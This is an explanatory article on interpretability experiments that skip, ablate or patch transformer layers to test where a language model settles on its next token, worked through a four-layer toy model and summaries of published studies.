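# Skipping and replacing layers to test where a language model settles on its next token

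## How skipping and patching test where a token is settled

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text through a stack of layers, usually dozens, and chooses the token using only the last layer's output. The chosen token is often already the leading candidate some layers before the last. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, ask at what depth the model settles on its next token and whether it needs the layers above that depth.

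Knowing where a token is settled could help engineers save computing time by dropping layers that make no difference. It could also help show how late in the computation a wrong answer can still change.

To test where a model settles on its next token, researchers skip a layer, overwrite its output, or copy in an internal state from a run on another prompt, and then check whether the model still ranks the same token first. Different tests can show the same token settling at different depths in the same model. This usually doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, because the tests measure different things.

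### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a text through the network. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this way of describing these networks in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Of the two small open models that Jacopin (2026) tested in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per vector, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector.

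Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write down the arithmetic for the usual design. A layer has two parts. The attention part fetches information from the tokens up to and including the current one and adds it to the vector; the feed-forward part then processes the vector at its own position and adds its result. Since both parts only add, a layer's contribution is the vector after the layer minus the vector before it. Write h(l) for the residual stream at one position after layer l, and F(l) for the function that layer l computes. Then

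h(l) = h(l−1) + F(l)(h(l−1)).

The formula hides one thing, which is that F(l) also draws on earlier positions through attention.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same token, which suits experiments.

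A token's logit margin is its logit minus that of its strongest rival. Greedy decoding picks the token with a positive margin. An intervention flips the answer when it pushes the original winner's margin below zero, and the flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit differences more than probabilities because the residual stream is a sum, so a contribution typically shifts the logit difference by an absolute amount. The same 2-logit shift can change a token's probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on its starting probability.

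### A toy model with four layers

Four layers of simple arithmetic are enough to show how the tests come apart. Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and its state at the last position is a pair of numbers (m, h). The number m is the margin of A over B, and it is all that the output matrix reads. The number h is information that the output matrix ignores but that later layers can use. (The plain h here is one number inside the state; h(l), with a depth in brackets, is the whole state after layer l.)

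We can take two prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and its right answer is Rome, which we call A. The counterfactual prompt is "The Louvre is in", a version changed so that the model gives a different answer. Its right answer is Paris, which we call B.

Both numbers start at 0. Layer 1 fetches the landmark from earlier in the text, adding 1 to h on the clean prompt and −1 on the counterfactual one. Layer 2 adds −1 to m whatever the prompt is. This is a bias toward Paris, like the one a model might have toward the more frequent word. Layer 3 looks up the city that goes with the landmark and adds 4h to m. Layer 4 adds 0.5m to m, which strengthens whichever answer is ahead.

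| After layer | Clean prompt (m, h) | Counterfactual prompt (m, h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| 4 | (4.5, 1) | (−7.5, −1) |

The clean run ends at a margin of 4.5 and gives the answer A, while the counterfactual run ends at −7.5 and gives B. Even though we know everything about this model, the question "at which layer does it settle on A?" has no single answer.

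### Reading a state without touching it

The mildest test, the logit lens, changes nothing in the run. It applies the last normalisation and the output matrix to the residual stream after some middle layer, as if that layer were the final one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) write this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* as LogitLens(h(l)) = W·Norm(h(l)), where W is the output matrix.

In the toy model, h is 1 from layer 1 onward, and with that value layers 2 to 4 will produce A. The lens cannot detect this because the output matrix does not read h. It shows only m, which gives a tie after layer 1, B after layer 2, and A after layer 3. A researcher with only these readings might report that the model first favored Paris and switched at layer 3.

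Readings in real models also go back and forth. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tracked the predictions of Llama 1 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, layer by layer on a short piece of Python code. For one token, the lens showed "range" as early as layer 7, stopped showing it between layers 22 and 26, and then showed it again. The final token can therefore first appear some twenty layers before it stays on top, so a claim about early settling has to specify which of these two depths is meant. Tokens in this example needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, and some that look easy, such as the "for" that opens a loop, needed all 32.

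The lens may also not work at all in the lower layers, because training fits the output matrix to the states that leave the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and describes "representational drift" from layer to layer as a difficulty even where the lens seems to work. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, first passes each state through a small linear map, trained for that layer so that the result comes close to the model's final prediction. This gives better readings in early layers, but they are partly a product of the map, which has learned to produce that prediction and which the model itself never runs.

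A lens shows what someone can decode from a state, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that state and whether it needs the layers that follow.

### Leaving layers out

To skip a layer is to pass its input on unchanged. One can put a switch g(l) into the formula for the forward pass:

h(l) = h(l−1) + g(l)·F(l)(h(l−1)),

with g(l) = 1 for a layer that runs and g(l) = 0 for a layer that the experimenter skips. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, define skipping with a switch of this kind. The layers above a skipped layer still run, but they now receive a different input.

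If we skip layer 4 of the toy model on the clean prompt, the margin m stays at 3 and A still wins. If we skip layer 3 instead, m is still −1 when it reaches layer 4, which adds −0.5, so the final margin is −1.5 and the model answers B. Skipping layer 3 therefore lowers the final margin by 6, from 4.5 to −1.5. Layer 3's missing contribution accounts for 4 of that drop. The other 2 come from layer 4, which now subtracts 0.5 instead of adding 1.5. Here the later layer makes the damage worse, but in real models later layers often make up for part of it, which is called self-repair. A skip always measures the layer's missing contribution and the later layers' response together.

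Experimenters can also skip a group of consecutive layers at once. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes skipping single layers and groups of two, four and eight. Group size affects how to interpret the result, because if two layers do the same job, one can compensate when only the other is skipped.

Early exit is the extreme case of skipping, in which the experimenter skips every layer above a given depth and reads the output there. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that this is the same operation as the logit lens. In the toy model, exiting after layer 2 gives B and exiting after layer 3 gives A, which matches the lens readings. So although the lens leaves the run unchanged, it shows which token the model would output if the remaining layers were removed.

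Early exit, which drops all the layers above a chosen point, is a harsh test of whether a model has settled on a token. Glavas and colleagues compared it with skipping evenly spaced layers in OPT-1.3B, an older model with 24 layers. For the same number of layers run, skipping evenly spaced layers left the final state closest to that of the intact model, and early exit left it furthest away. The experiment is dated, but the caution it suggests is general. When a token doesn't appear at an early exit, the model may not have settled on it yet, or it may have settled on it in a form that the missing top layers would have converted for the output matrix.

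Skipping experiments can also differ in which tokens the skip covers. Glavas and colleagues ran the prompt through the full network and skipped layers only for generated tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for the whole text. In a second version, they skipped it only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer over the prompt also damages how the model processes the question, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the layer helps choose the final token. Effects can also build up over many generated tokens, which is a separate issue.

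Skipping layers for speed is a poor guide to where a token is settled. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) compares two current methods, ConfLayers and SWIFT, which search for layers to drop while the model is generating text and repeat the search every 30 and 25 generation steps, respectively. These methods look for layers that can be removed with little harm. Finding them is useful to an engineer, but because they were chosen for being removable, they are not a fair sample of what late layers do.

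### Ablation

Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's contribution, whether the component is a whole layer, its attention part alone, or something smaller. The experimenter has to replace the contribution with some value, and three choices are common. Zero ablation uses zeros, which for a whole layer is the same as skipping it. Mean ablation uses the component's average contribution over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's contribution on one other prompt.

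Layer 2 of the toy model shows why the choice of ablation matters. It adds −1 on every prompt. Zero ablation removes this, and the clean margin rises from 4.5 to 6. Mean ablation over the two prompts and resample ablation both put −1 back, so neither changes the margin. Layer 2 is involved in the answer in the sense that it lowers the margin of A on every prompt, but it plays no part in telling the Colosseum from the Louvre.

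Layer 4 adds 1.5 on the clean prompt and −2.5 on the counterfactual one, for an average of −0.5. The clean run ends at 3 if the layer's contribution is replaced with zeros, 2.5 if it is replaced with the average, and 0.5 if it is replaced with the counterfactual value. The answer is A in all three cases, but the margin shrinks from each to the next.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for activations, but they prefer using values from a second prompt to either. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, treats zero ablation as a fallback for when no contrasting prompt is available, because it puts the network into states it would not normally reach. Zero ablation may therefore disrupt an answer only because it causes these unusual states.

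### Patching in values from another prompt

Patching replaces an internal value from one run of a model with the matching value from another. In outline, the procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda starts with two prompts that are alike except for one fact that changes the answer. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second, overwriting the value at one chosen place with the saved one. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher checks how much the output has changed, then repeats the test for every place of interest.

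The result of a patch depends heavily on what the experimenter overwrites. A state patch replaces the whole residual stream at a chosen position and depth, including everything the layers up to that depth have written there. A contribution patch replaces only what one layer or group of layers adds to the stream. For a single layer, a contribution patch is the same as resample ablation with the counterfactual prompt as the source.

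A state patch after layer 1 of the toy model replaces (0, 1) with (0, −1). Layers 2 to 4 then operate as usual, and the run ends at −7.5, with answer B. A state patch before layer 1 changes nothing, because both prompts have the state (0, 0) there.

A contribution patch at layer 3 replaces the 4 that the layer adds on the clean prompt with the −4 it adds on the counterfactual one. The margin falls from −1 to −5, layer 4 adds another −2.5, and the answer becomes B. At layer 4, the same kind of patch replaces 1.5 with −2.5. The margin goes from 3 to 0.5, so the answer is still A.

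This table compares all the tests on the clean prompt. The lens column gives the margin at that depth, and the other columns give the margin at the end of the run.

| Layer | Lens after this layer | Layer skipped | Mean ablation | Contribution patch | State patch after this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (tie) | −1.5 (B) | −1.5 (B) | −7.5 (B) | −7.5 (B) |
| 2 | −1 (B) | 6 (A) | 4.5 (A) | 4.5 (A) | −7.5 (B) |
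| 3 | 3 (A) | −1.5 (B) | −1.5 (B) | −7.5 (B) | −7.5 (B) |
| 4 | 4.5 (A) | 3 (A) | 2.5 (A) | 0.5 (A) | −7.5 (B) |

The layer at which the model settles on A depends on what "settled" means. After layer 1, the state already contains enough to fix the outcome, provided the remaining layers run as usual. Layer 3 is where A takes the lead for good, and it is also the last layer needed for A to win. If "settled" means that overwriting the state can no longer change the answer, the model never settles, because a state patch turns A into B even after layer 4. Each of these answers is correct, so commitment depth, the depth from which a test finds the chosen token settled, has a value only once someone has named the test.

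The entry for a contribution patch at layer 4 would show no effect if we counted only flips, although the patch removed 4 of the 4.5 points of margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem with all yes-or-no measures. Many components usually contribute to the result, and a measure with a threshold can miss a substantial contributor or give all the credit to the one that happened to push the total past the threshold.

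State patches are harder to interpret in a real model than in the toy example because a real model has many token positions. A patch changes only one or a few of them, and attention in later layers can bring back the original information from the rest. An early patch at the last position, where the model predicts the next token, therefore tends to have little effect, while a late one tends to determine the answer. Gupta and colleagues observed this when they copied states from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D after early patches, but after patches beyond the middle layers it answered "positive" or "negative", which were not among the options.

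At the landmark's position the order reverses. Early patches work there and late ones don't, because attention has already copied the needed information to the last position. Jacopin patched states at the positions of a sentence's subject in Llama 3.2 1B. Patches in the lowest four layers changed 22.5% of the predictions, and patches in the top four, layers 12 to 15, changed none. He concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12. That seems too strong, because the result shows only that the subject's own positions have stopped mattering by then. The last position might still be working on the answer in layers 12 to 15, and the patches would still change nothing. Patches at earlier positions must eventually fail in any case, since nothing there can affect the next token once the last layer's attention has run.

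The choice of layer to patch can also distort comparisons between models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compares a Llama model and an OLMo model using a score for how lopsided a patching effect is. With patching at layer 16, the score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo. At layer 12, the scores were much closer, at −0.28 and −0.54. The paper's explanation is that Llama had already settled on its next token by layer 16, so the measurement there was taken too late.

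*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, notes that a patch can also mislead simply because the imported value clashes with its new context and that clash changes the output. It recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. If those flip the answer as often as the original patch does, the flips carry little information about the fact under study.

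### What the model needs, and what is enough

In the toy results, the state after layer 1 already determines the answer, yet the answer is wrong without layer 3. These results are compatible because the state can be sufficient to determine the answer while layer 3 is still necessary to compute it from that state.

The direction of a patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. When an experimenter puts the clean state after layer 1 into the counterfactual run, that run ends at 4.5 with the answer A, so the state was sufficient to produce A. Researchers call this direction denoising. Noising overwrites part of a clean run with counterfactual values to test whether the model needs that part. Skipping and the other ablations belong with noising because they also test what the model needs.

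Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with two small circuits in which components A and B feed into a third, C. (These letters stand for parts of the network, not for the toy model's answers.) In the first circuit, C needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupt. In the second, C needs only one of them. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. Noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, so an experimenter who noises one component at a time will conclude that neither matters.

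A skipping experiment may find no flips because a second circuit supports the same token, so skipping each circuit separately doesn't show that the model can do without both. For example, if the toy model had a second copy of layer 3, the margin entering layer 4 on the clean prompt would be 7. Skipping either copy would leave a margin of 3, so A would still win. Skipping both would lower the margin to −1, and B would win.

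Denoising can also mislead, because a late patch can restore the answer even when its own layer did nothing important. The patched value already contains the effects of every earlier layer in the clean run. In the toy model, patching in the clean state from after layer 4 restores A, but so does patching in the clean state from after layer 1.

If a patch shows that the state halfway up the model is sufficient for the answer, it doesn't follow that an engineer could delete the upper half, because those layers still ran during the test. To show that the model can do without them, researchers have to remove them, preferably as a group. They also have to measure changes in the margin between the leading tokens, not just whether the top token changes, to show that the layers have no influence even on close calls.

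### Default answers

All the tests so far started from the Colosseum prompt. With the Louvre prompt, the answer stays B whichever single layer is skipped. Skipping layer 1 or layer 3 ends the run at −1.5, skipping layer 2 ends it at −6, and skipping layer 4 ends it at −5.

The layers work as they did before, with layer 3 contributing −4 here and 4 on the clean prompt. But layer 2's constant push makes the model choose B when it has no information about the landmark, so removing that information doesn't change the answer. The flip rate for skipping layer 3 is 100% on Colosseum prompts, 0% on Louvre prompts, and 50% on an even mix. An experimenter who collected only Louvre prompts would find no flips at any depth and might well report that the model had settled before layer 1.

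Real models have defaults too. Using the tuned lens on four models released before 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that early layers ranked very common tokens highest. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions, and the model had replaced nearly 80% of those early top tokens by the end. Since the lens itself might favour common tokens, the researchers trained versions that learned much less from them, and the pattern remained. On the sentiment task, the average reading favoured "positive" until the last layer, and on multiple-choice questions the middle layers somewhat favoured option A.

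In a skipping test on mostly favourable film reviews, the model can still answer "positive" when late layers are skipped simply because that is its fallback. The unfavourable reviews therefore provide most of the evidence, and a single flip rate over the whole set dilutes it. Reporting a separate flip rate for each answer shows this problem and requires no extra runs. Margins also help because they can show an effect even when the answer doesn't flip. On the Louvre prompt, skipping layer 3 shrinks B's lead from 7.5 to 1.5.

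Patching from a prompt with a different answer gets around the difficulty more directly, because it adds evidence for the other answer rather than only removing evidence. Putting layer 3's clean contribution into the Louvre run changes the answer to A. This works only if the model gives different answers to the two prompts, so experimenters have to check that it does. Jacopin started with 1,866 prompt pairs and kept the 89 on which Llama 3.2 1B predicted both answers correctly.

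A similar problem arises when the intact model rarely shows the behaviour being tested, because a drop from near zero is weak evidence that an intervention destroyed it. In another of Jacopin's experiments, Gemma 2 2B completed ten rhyming couplets with different groups of layers skipped. The intact model rhymed in only 2 of the 10. With layers 22 to 25 skipped it rhymed in none, which he takes as evidence that those layers are necessary for committing to a rhyme. But that is a loss of only two rhymes, and skipping just layers 24 and 25, part of the same group, raised the count to 8.

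### Depth in the network and progress through a written argument

The word "commitment" has a different meaning in research on models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut such chains short after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and looked for the sentence that brought the largest jump in confidence. That sentence often came after only 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

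Those percentages measure progress through a text. Each token in the chain gets its own forward pass through the layers, so a model can reach its answer in an early sentence and still need its top layers to produce every token of that sentence. The term "early exit" can be confusing here because Scalena and colleagues use it for ending the written reasoning early, while in work on layers it means stopping a forward pass before the last layer.

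*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws a distinction that also applies across layers. It separates whether a model with a half-finished chain could give the correct answer if asked now from whether that answer then stays correct at every later checkpoint. In the layer case, "range" first appeared at layer 7, but only after layer 26 had it returned and stayed.

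## Skipping one layer at a time

The simplest skipping experiment leaves out one layer, runs all the others, and repeats this for every layer in the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported this experiment in an appendix. Only the first layer was crucial. Leaving out any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. But perplexity depends on the probability of the token that actually came next, averaged over a whole text, so it can stay almost flat while the model's first choice changes in many places.

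### Deleting layers and swapping neighbours

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted those changes. They tested four GPT-2 models, which have 12 to 48 layers, and four Pythia models, which have 24 or 32. These models date from 2019 and 2023 and have at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the exact numbers are out of date. The test text was a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection that resembles both families' training data. The researchers ran the text with each layer deleted in turn, then with each pair of neighbouring layers in reverse order.

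Three measures compare each altered model with the intact one. The first is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical. The third is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without any retraining. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeats this range in its NeurIPS version. The earlier version defines "relative accuracy" as agreement with the intact model. If the range refers to that measure, altering one layer changes the top token at 5–28% of positions, or 50,000 to 280,000 of the million. It is fair to call a model "robust" when it loses a whole layer and still works this well, but these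 are a lot of changed tokens for someone who wants to know where the model settles on a token.

Agreement with the full model is easy to confuse with accuracy on the real text. Suppose a model predicts 500 of 1,000 tokens correctly, and 450 with one layer skipped. It has kept 90% of its accuracy, but its top token may have changed at 200 positions: 80 from right to wrong, 30 from wrong to right, and 90 from one wrong token to another.

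Deleting or swapping layers does the most damage at the two ends of the stack. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruins the model, which then spreads its probability thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers has a similar effect on Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly keeps its predictions. Deleting or swapping the layers in between does little damage. The 72–95% range probably describes these middle layers, since it can hardly include the first. Lad and colleagues found much the same pattern by depth when they scored the altered models on three standard benchmarks.

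GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia overall, and the researchers suspect two reasons. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Its layers are also smaller. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia has 24, so deleting one layer removes about 2% of GPT-2 XL's layers and 4% of Pythia's. Comparisons of flip rates between models of different depth need to account for this.

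Swapping two neighbouring middle layers does less harm than deleting one of them. Both layers still run after a swap, but each receives an input it would not normally get, so much of what middle layers add seems not to depend on their exact order. Lad and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble of shallower networks that vote on the output, where losing one voter rarely changes the result. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing one, may also limit the harm. Neither explanation implies that a model could lose many layers at once, as pruning requires.

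### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues use the deletions and several other measurements to propose that a model works through four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The evidence is the damage from deleting the first layer and the finding that early attention gives more weight to the previous five tokens than later attention does. Csordás and colleagues point out that this weight could decline in later layers either because attention reaches further back or because it covers a broader set of tokens.

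The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up information about meaning. The logit lens shows little progress toward the final token here, but simple classifiers trained on the internal states get better at a task about word meaning in context, and do best around the middle layers. In the third stage, prediction ensembling, the model turns this information into a prediction. From about halfway through the layers, the lens readings approach the model's final output, and "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens, become common.

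In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it, and the entropy of the lens readings falls. The 2024 text calls this stage residual sharpening, and the conference version calls it residual calibration. Lad and colleagues found further support for it by running groups of five layers twice. Repeating groups from the upper half made the final distribution more concentrated than in the intact model, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores.

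The deletion results support only part of this scheme. The first layer stands out and, less consistently, so does the last, but deleting any layer in between has much the same effect. The evidence for a border between the second and third stages comes from the lens, the neuron counts and a closer look at the swaps. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, when a layer is moved one place down, its feed-forward part produces output similar to what the replaced layer would have produced. This similarity drops sharply about halfway up the model.

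Lad and colleagues describe the borders between stages as approximate. They note that several stages may overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Because the stages describe averages over many tokens, they can't show when the model settles on any particular token.

### Tracing a skip through the layers above it

Csordás and colleagues studied how skipping a layer affects each layer above it. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, and they repeated much of the work on smaller and larger Llama models and on three Qwen 3 models. Most of their measurements use ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers.

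The test needs two runs on the same text. The first records the residual stream after every layer, and the second does the same with layer s skipped. Write c(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) for what layer l contributes in the intact run, and c′(l) for what it contributes in the run with the skip. For every layer l above s, the effect of the skip is

‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l adds exactly what it would have added anyway, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original contribution. For the output, the researchers use ‖y − y′‖, the length of the difference between the two lists of token probabilities.

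In the four-layer toy model, skipping layer 2 on the Colosseum prompt has no effect on layer 3, which reads only h and still adds 4, but it raises layer 4's contribution from 1.5 to 2, an effect of 0.33. Skipping layer 3 lowers layer 4's contribution from 1.5 to −0.5, an effect of 1.33.

Each value that Csordás and colleagues report is the maximum over all positions and prompts. They chose the maximum because a model might use some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires deep computation. But a single sensitive position anywhere in ten maths problems is enough to make a layer look important, so the values are a poor guide to how much a layer matters for a typical token.

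In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer from the first half strongly changes what the layers above it contribute, while skipping one from the second half has a much smaller effect on them. But the second-half layers are about as important for the output probabilities as the first-half ones. The authors conclude that late layers do important work, but mostly without building on each other's results.

### Effects on later tokens

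A layer's computation at one position can influence the next token and, through attention, tokens further on. To separate these effects, Csordás and colleagues used the version of their test that skips the layer only up to a random position and measures changes only after it. Every layer ran at the measured positions, so any change there must have come through attention to the altered positions.

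Except for some layers at the very top, skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed the later layers' contributions at the following positions. Skipping a second-half layer also changed the output probabilities at those positions much less than skipping a first-half layer did. So the second-half layers affect the probabilities of the current token but have little effect on later tokens.

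The network's structure partly explains this. Like patches at earlier positions, these skips must lose their effect by the last layer, because no attention step remains to carry it. But the structure doesn't explain why the effect fades around the middle, with half of the attention steps still to come.

The test also keeps the text fixed. During generation, a late layer that changes the current token also changes the input for later tokens.

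The same contrast between the two halves appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. It is weaker but still present in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B behaves differently in its lower layers, which hardly build on each other's results from earlier positions. The model seems to start combining information across positions only around layer 40 of 64, and from there on all the earlier computation matters.

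Later work found similar patterns. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model have substantially less influence on the layers after them. It also finds that layers shift from mostly erasing what is already in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it, and that this shift happens at about the same fraction of total depth as models grow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the test with a random position to ProGen2 and ProGen3, models trained on protein sequences. Skipping an early layer usually changes later layers a lot, while skipping a late one often has only a minor effect.

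### The logit-lens check

If the second half of the model works mainly on the current prediction, the prediction read out after each layer should approach the final one in that half. Csordás and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens after every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the model's final distribution, and counted how many of the top five tokens the two shared. The divergence begins to drop, and the overlap to rise sharply, at about the depth where skipping a layer stops affecting later tokens.

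Two other measurements also change there. Layer contributions become much smaller relative to the residual stream, except in the last few layers. They also tend to point against the existing stream in much of the first half, which the authors interpret as erasing information, and along it in the second half.

It is good evidence that something changes around the middle, but weaker evidence about when the model settles on a token. As with h in the toy model, a state can contain the information that determines the answer before the output matrix can decode it, so a sudden improvement in the lens may partly reflect a change in how that information is encoded. Overlap among the top five tokens also ignores their order, so a model could keep the same five candidates from the middle onward and still change which one ranks first in the last layer.

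### Changed probabilities and changed tokens

Csordás and colleagues report no flip rates, and nobody can work them out from the size of the change in the probabilities alone. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and skipping a layer changes these to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The distance between the two lists is √(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.19, and the top token stays the same. If the probabilities are instead 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19, and the skip changes them to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, the distance is about 0.014, roughly a thirteenth as large, but the top token changes.

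If the gap between the two leading candidates is g, a skip can change the top token only if the distance is at least g/√2, because the smallest change that closes the gap moves half of it from the leader to the rival. In the first example g is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.21, so a distance of 0.19 could not have changed the top token. A distance above the threshold makes a change possible but not certain, since the leader may have lost probability to many weak candidates. For the same reason, a large KL divergence does not guarantee that the top token changed.

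The table below shows what each study measures. It includes *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, which applies the same methods to models with a different training history.

| Study | What it skips | What it measures | Does it count changed tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | One layer at all positions | Agreement on the top token, KL divergence and entropy over a million tokens | Yes |
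| Csordás and colleagues | One layer, at all positions or only up to a random one | Largest change in later contributions and in probabilities, mostly over ten maths problems | No |
| *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* | Single layers and groups of two, four and eight | Changes in contributions and probabilities for single layers; task accuracy for single layers and groups | Only when a right answer becomes wrong or the reverse |

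The first two studies are compatible, although one calls the middle layers dispensable and the other finds nearly every layer important for the current token. Skipping a layer can leave the model's top token unchanged at most of a million positions and still strongly shift the probabilities at the most sensitive position in ten maths problems.

### Harder questions

If a model solved harder problems by adding more steps on top of one another, its upper layers should matter more for them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a number they call the depth score. With e(l) for the measured effect of skipping layer l, the score is

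d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l),

which is the average layer number, weighted by effect. For a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If all four layers had the same effect, it would be 2.5.

They computed the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to link several facts. With 20 random examples at each level, the score did not rise with problem difficulty or with the number of facts to link.

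They also replaced the state of one token at one depth with an average state, to find the depth at which the model no longer needs that token. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, and the tokens for later steps of the calculation did not matter for more layers than the others. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they also did not use more layers for later steps.

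These results are evidence against the idea that the models solve a multi-step problem by computing each step in a higher layer than the last. They don't show that the late layers do the same amount of work on easy and hard questions. The depth score uses effects on later positions, so it would miss any extra work the late layers do on the current token. A small shift could also go undetected with only twenty examples per level.

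### Whether the pattern depends on training

All the models so far had their full depth from the start of training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares such a model with models that began shallow and gained layers during training. At each growth step, the researchers inserted four copies of existing layers in the middle. Their two methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, differ in which layers they copy. The grown models had the same data, final depth and main training settings as the ordinary model. The larger version has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers.

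At that size, the grown models predict unseen text about as well as the ordinary one, but they use their depth differently. In one test, the prompt lists values for several variables, such as o=23 and k=3, and the model has to give the value of one of them. Measured with the tuned lens, the ordinary model's accuracy is close to its final value by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy keeps improving up to the last layer. The grown models also have higher depth scores on both MATH and MQuAKE, and they lose substantially more accuracy when late layers are missing.

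The study measures effects from layer to layer only for single skips. For groups, it measures accuracy after skipping the whole group or swapping it with the neighbouring one. Swapping single layers has little effect on any of the models, except at the bottom of the stack, so most of the difference between the models appears only with larger groups. The ordinary model's accuracy soon falls as the groups get larger, reaching the level of guessing with groups of eight in the middle. The grown models lose relatively little with groups of up to four and stay above guessing with eight.

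So neither the architecture nor good text prediction forces a model to have a weak second half. The evidence is less clear for the smaller, 360-million-parameter models, where LIDAS scored no higher than the ordinary model on MQuAKE and the tuned-lens readings varied by task. The study also tested LN-Scaling, a change to the normalisation intended to make deep layers more useful, but it moved the depth score toward the earlier layers.

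Csordás and colleagues found another sign that training affects how many layers a model uses. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems. Models that had to predict only the answers used more of their layers than models that also had to predict the questions. The researchers suggest that trying to predict unpredictable questions takes up capacity. They inspected only four examples, so this evidence is tentative. When they instead fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an already trained model, on similar problems, the change in layer use was mostly small and affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

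### Refinement or decision

Csordás and colleagues say that the second half of the network refines the probability distribution of the current token. Their experiments support this well for the models they tested, if it means that late layers work mainly on the current prediction and prepare little for later tokens. But "refines" also suggests small corrections to a choice the model has already made, which their experiments don't establish. The results of Lad and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since deleting even one layer changes the top token at a noticeable share of positions.

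A second toy model shows how all the tests could suggest refinement even though the late layers determine the answer. Halfway through the layers, the margin of A over B is −1, so B is ahead. Three late layers then each add 1 to the margin, regardless of what the others do, and no later position uses the result. The final margin is 2, so A is ahead.

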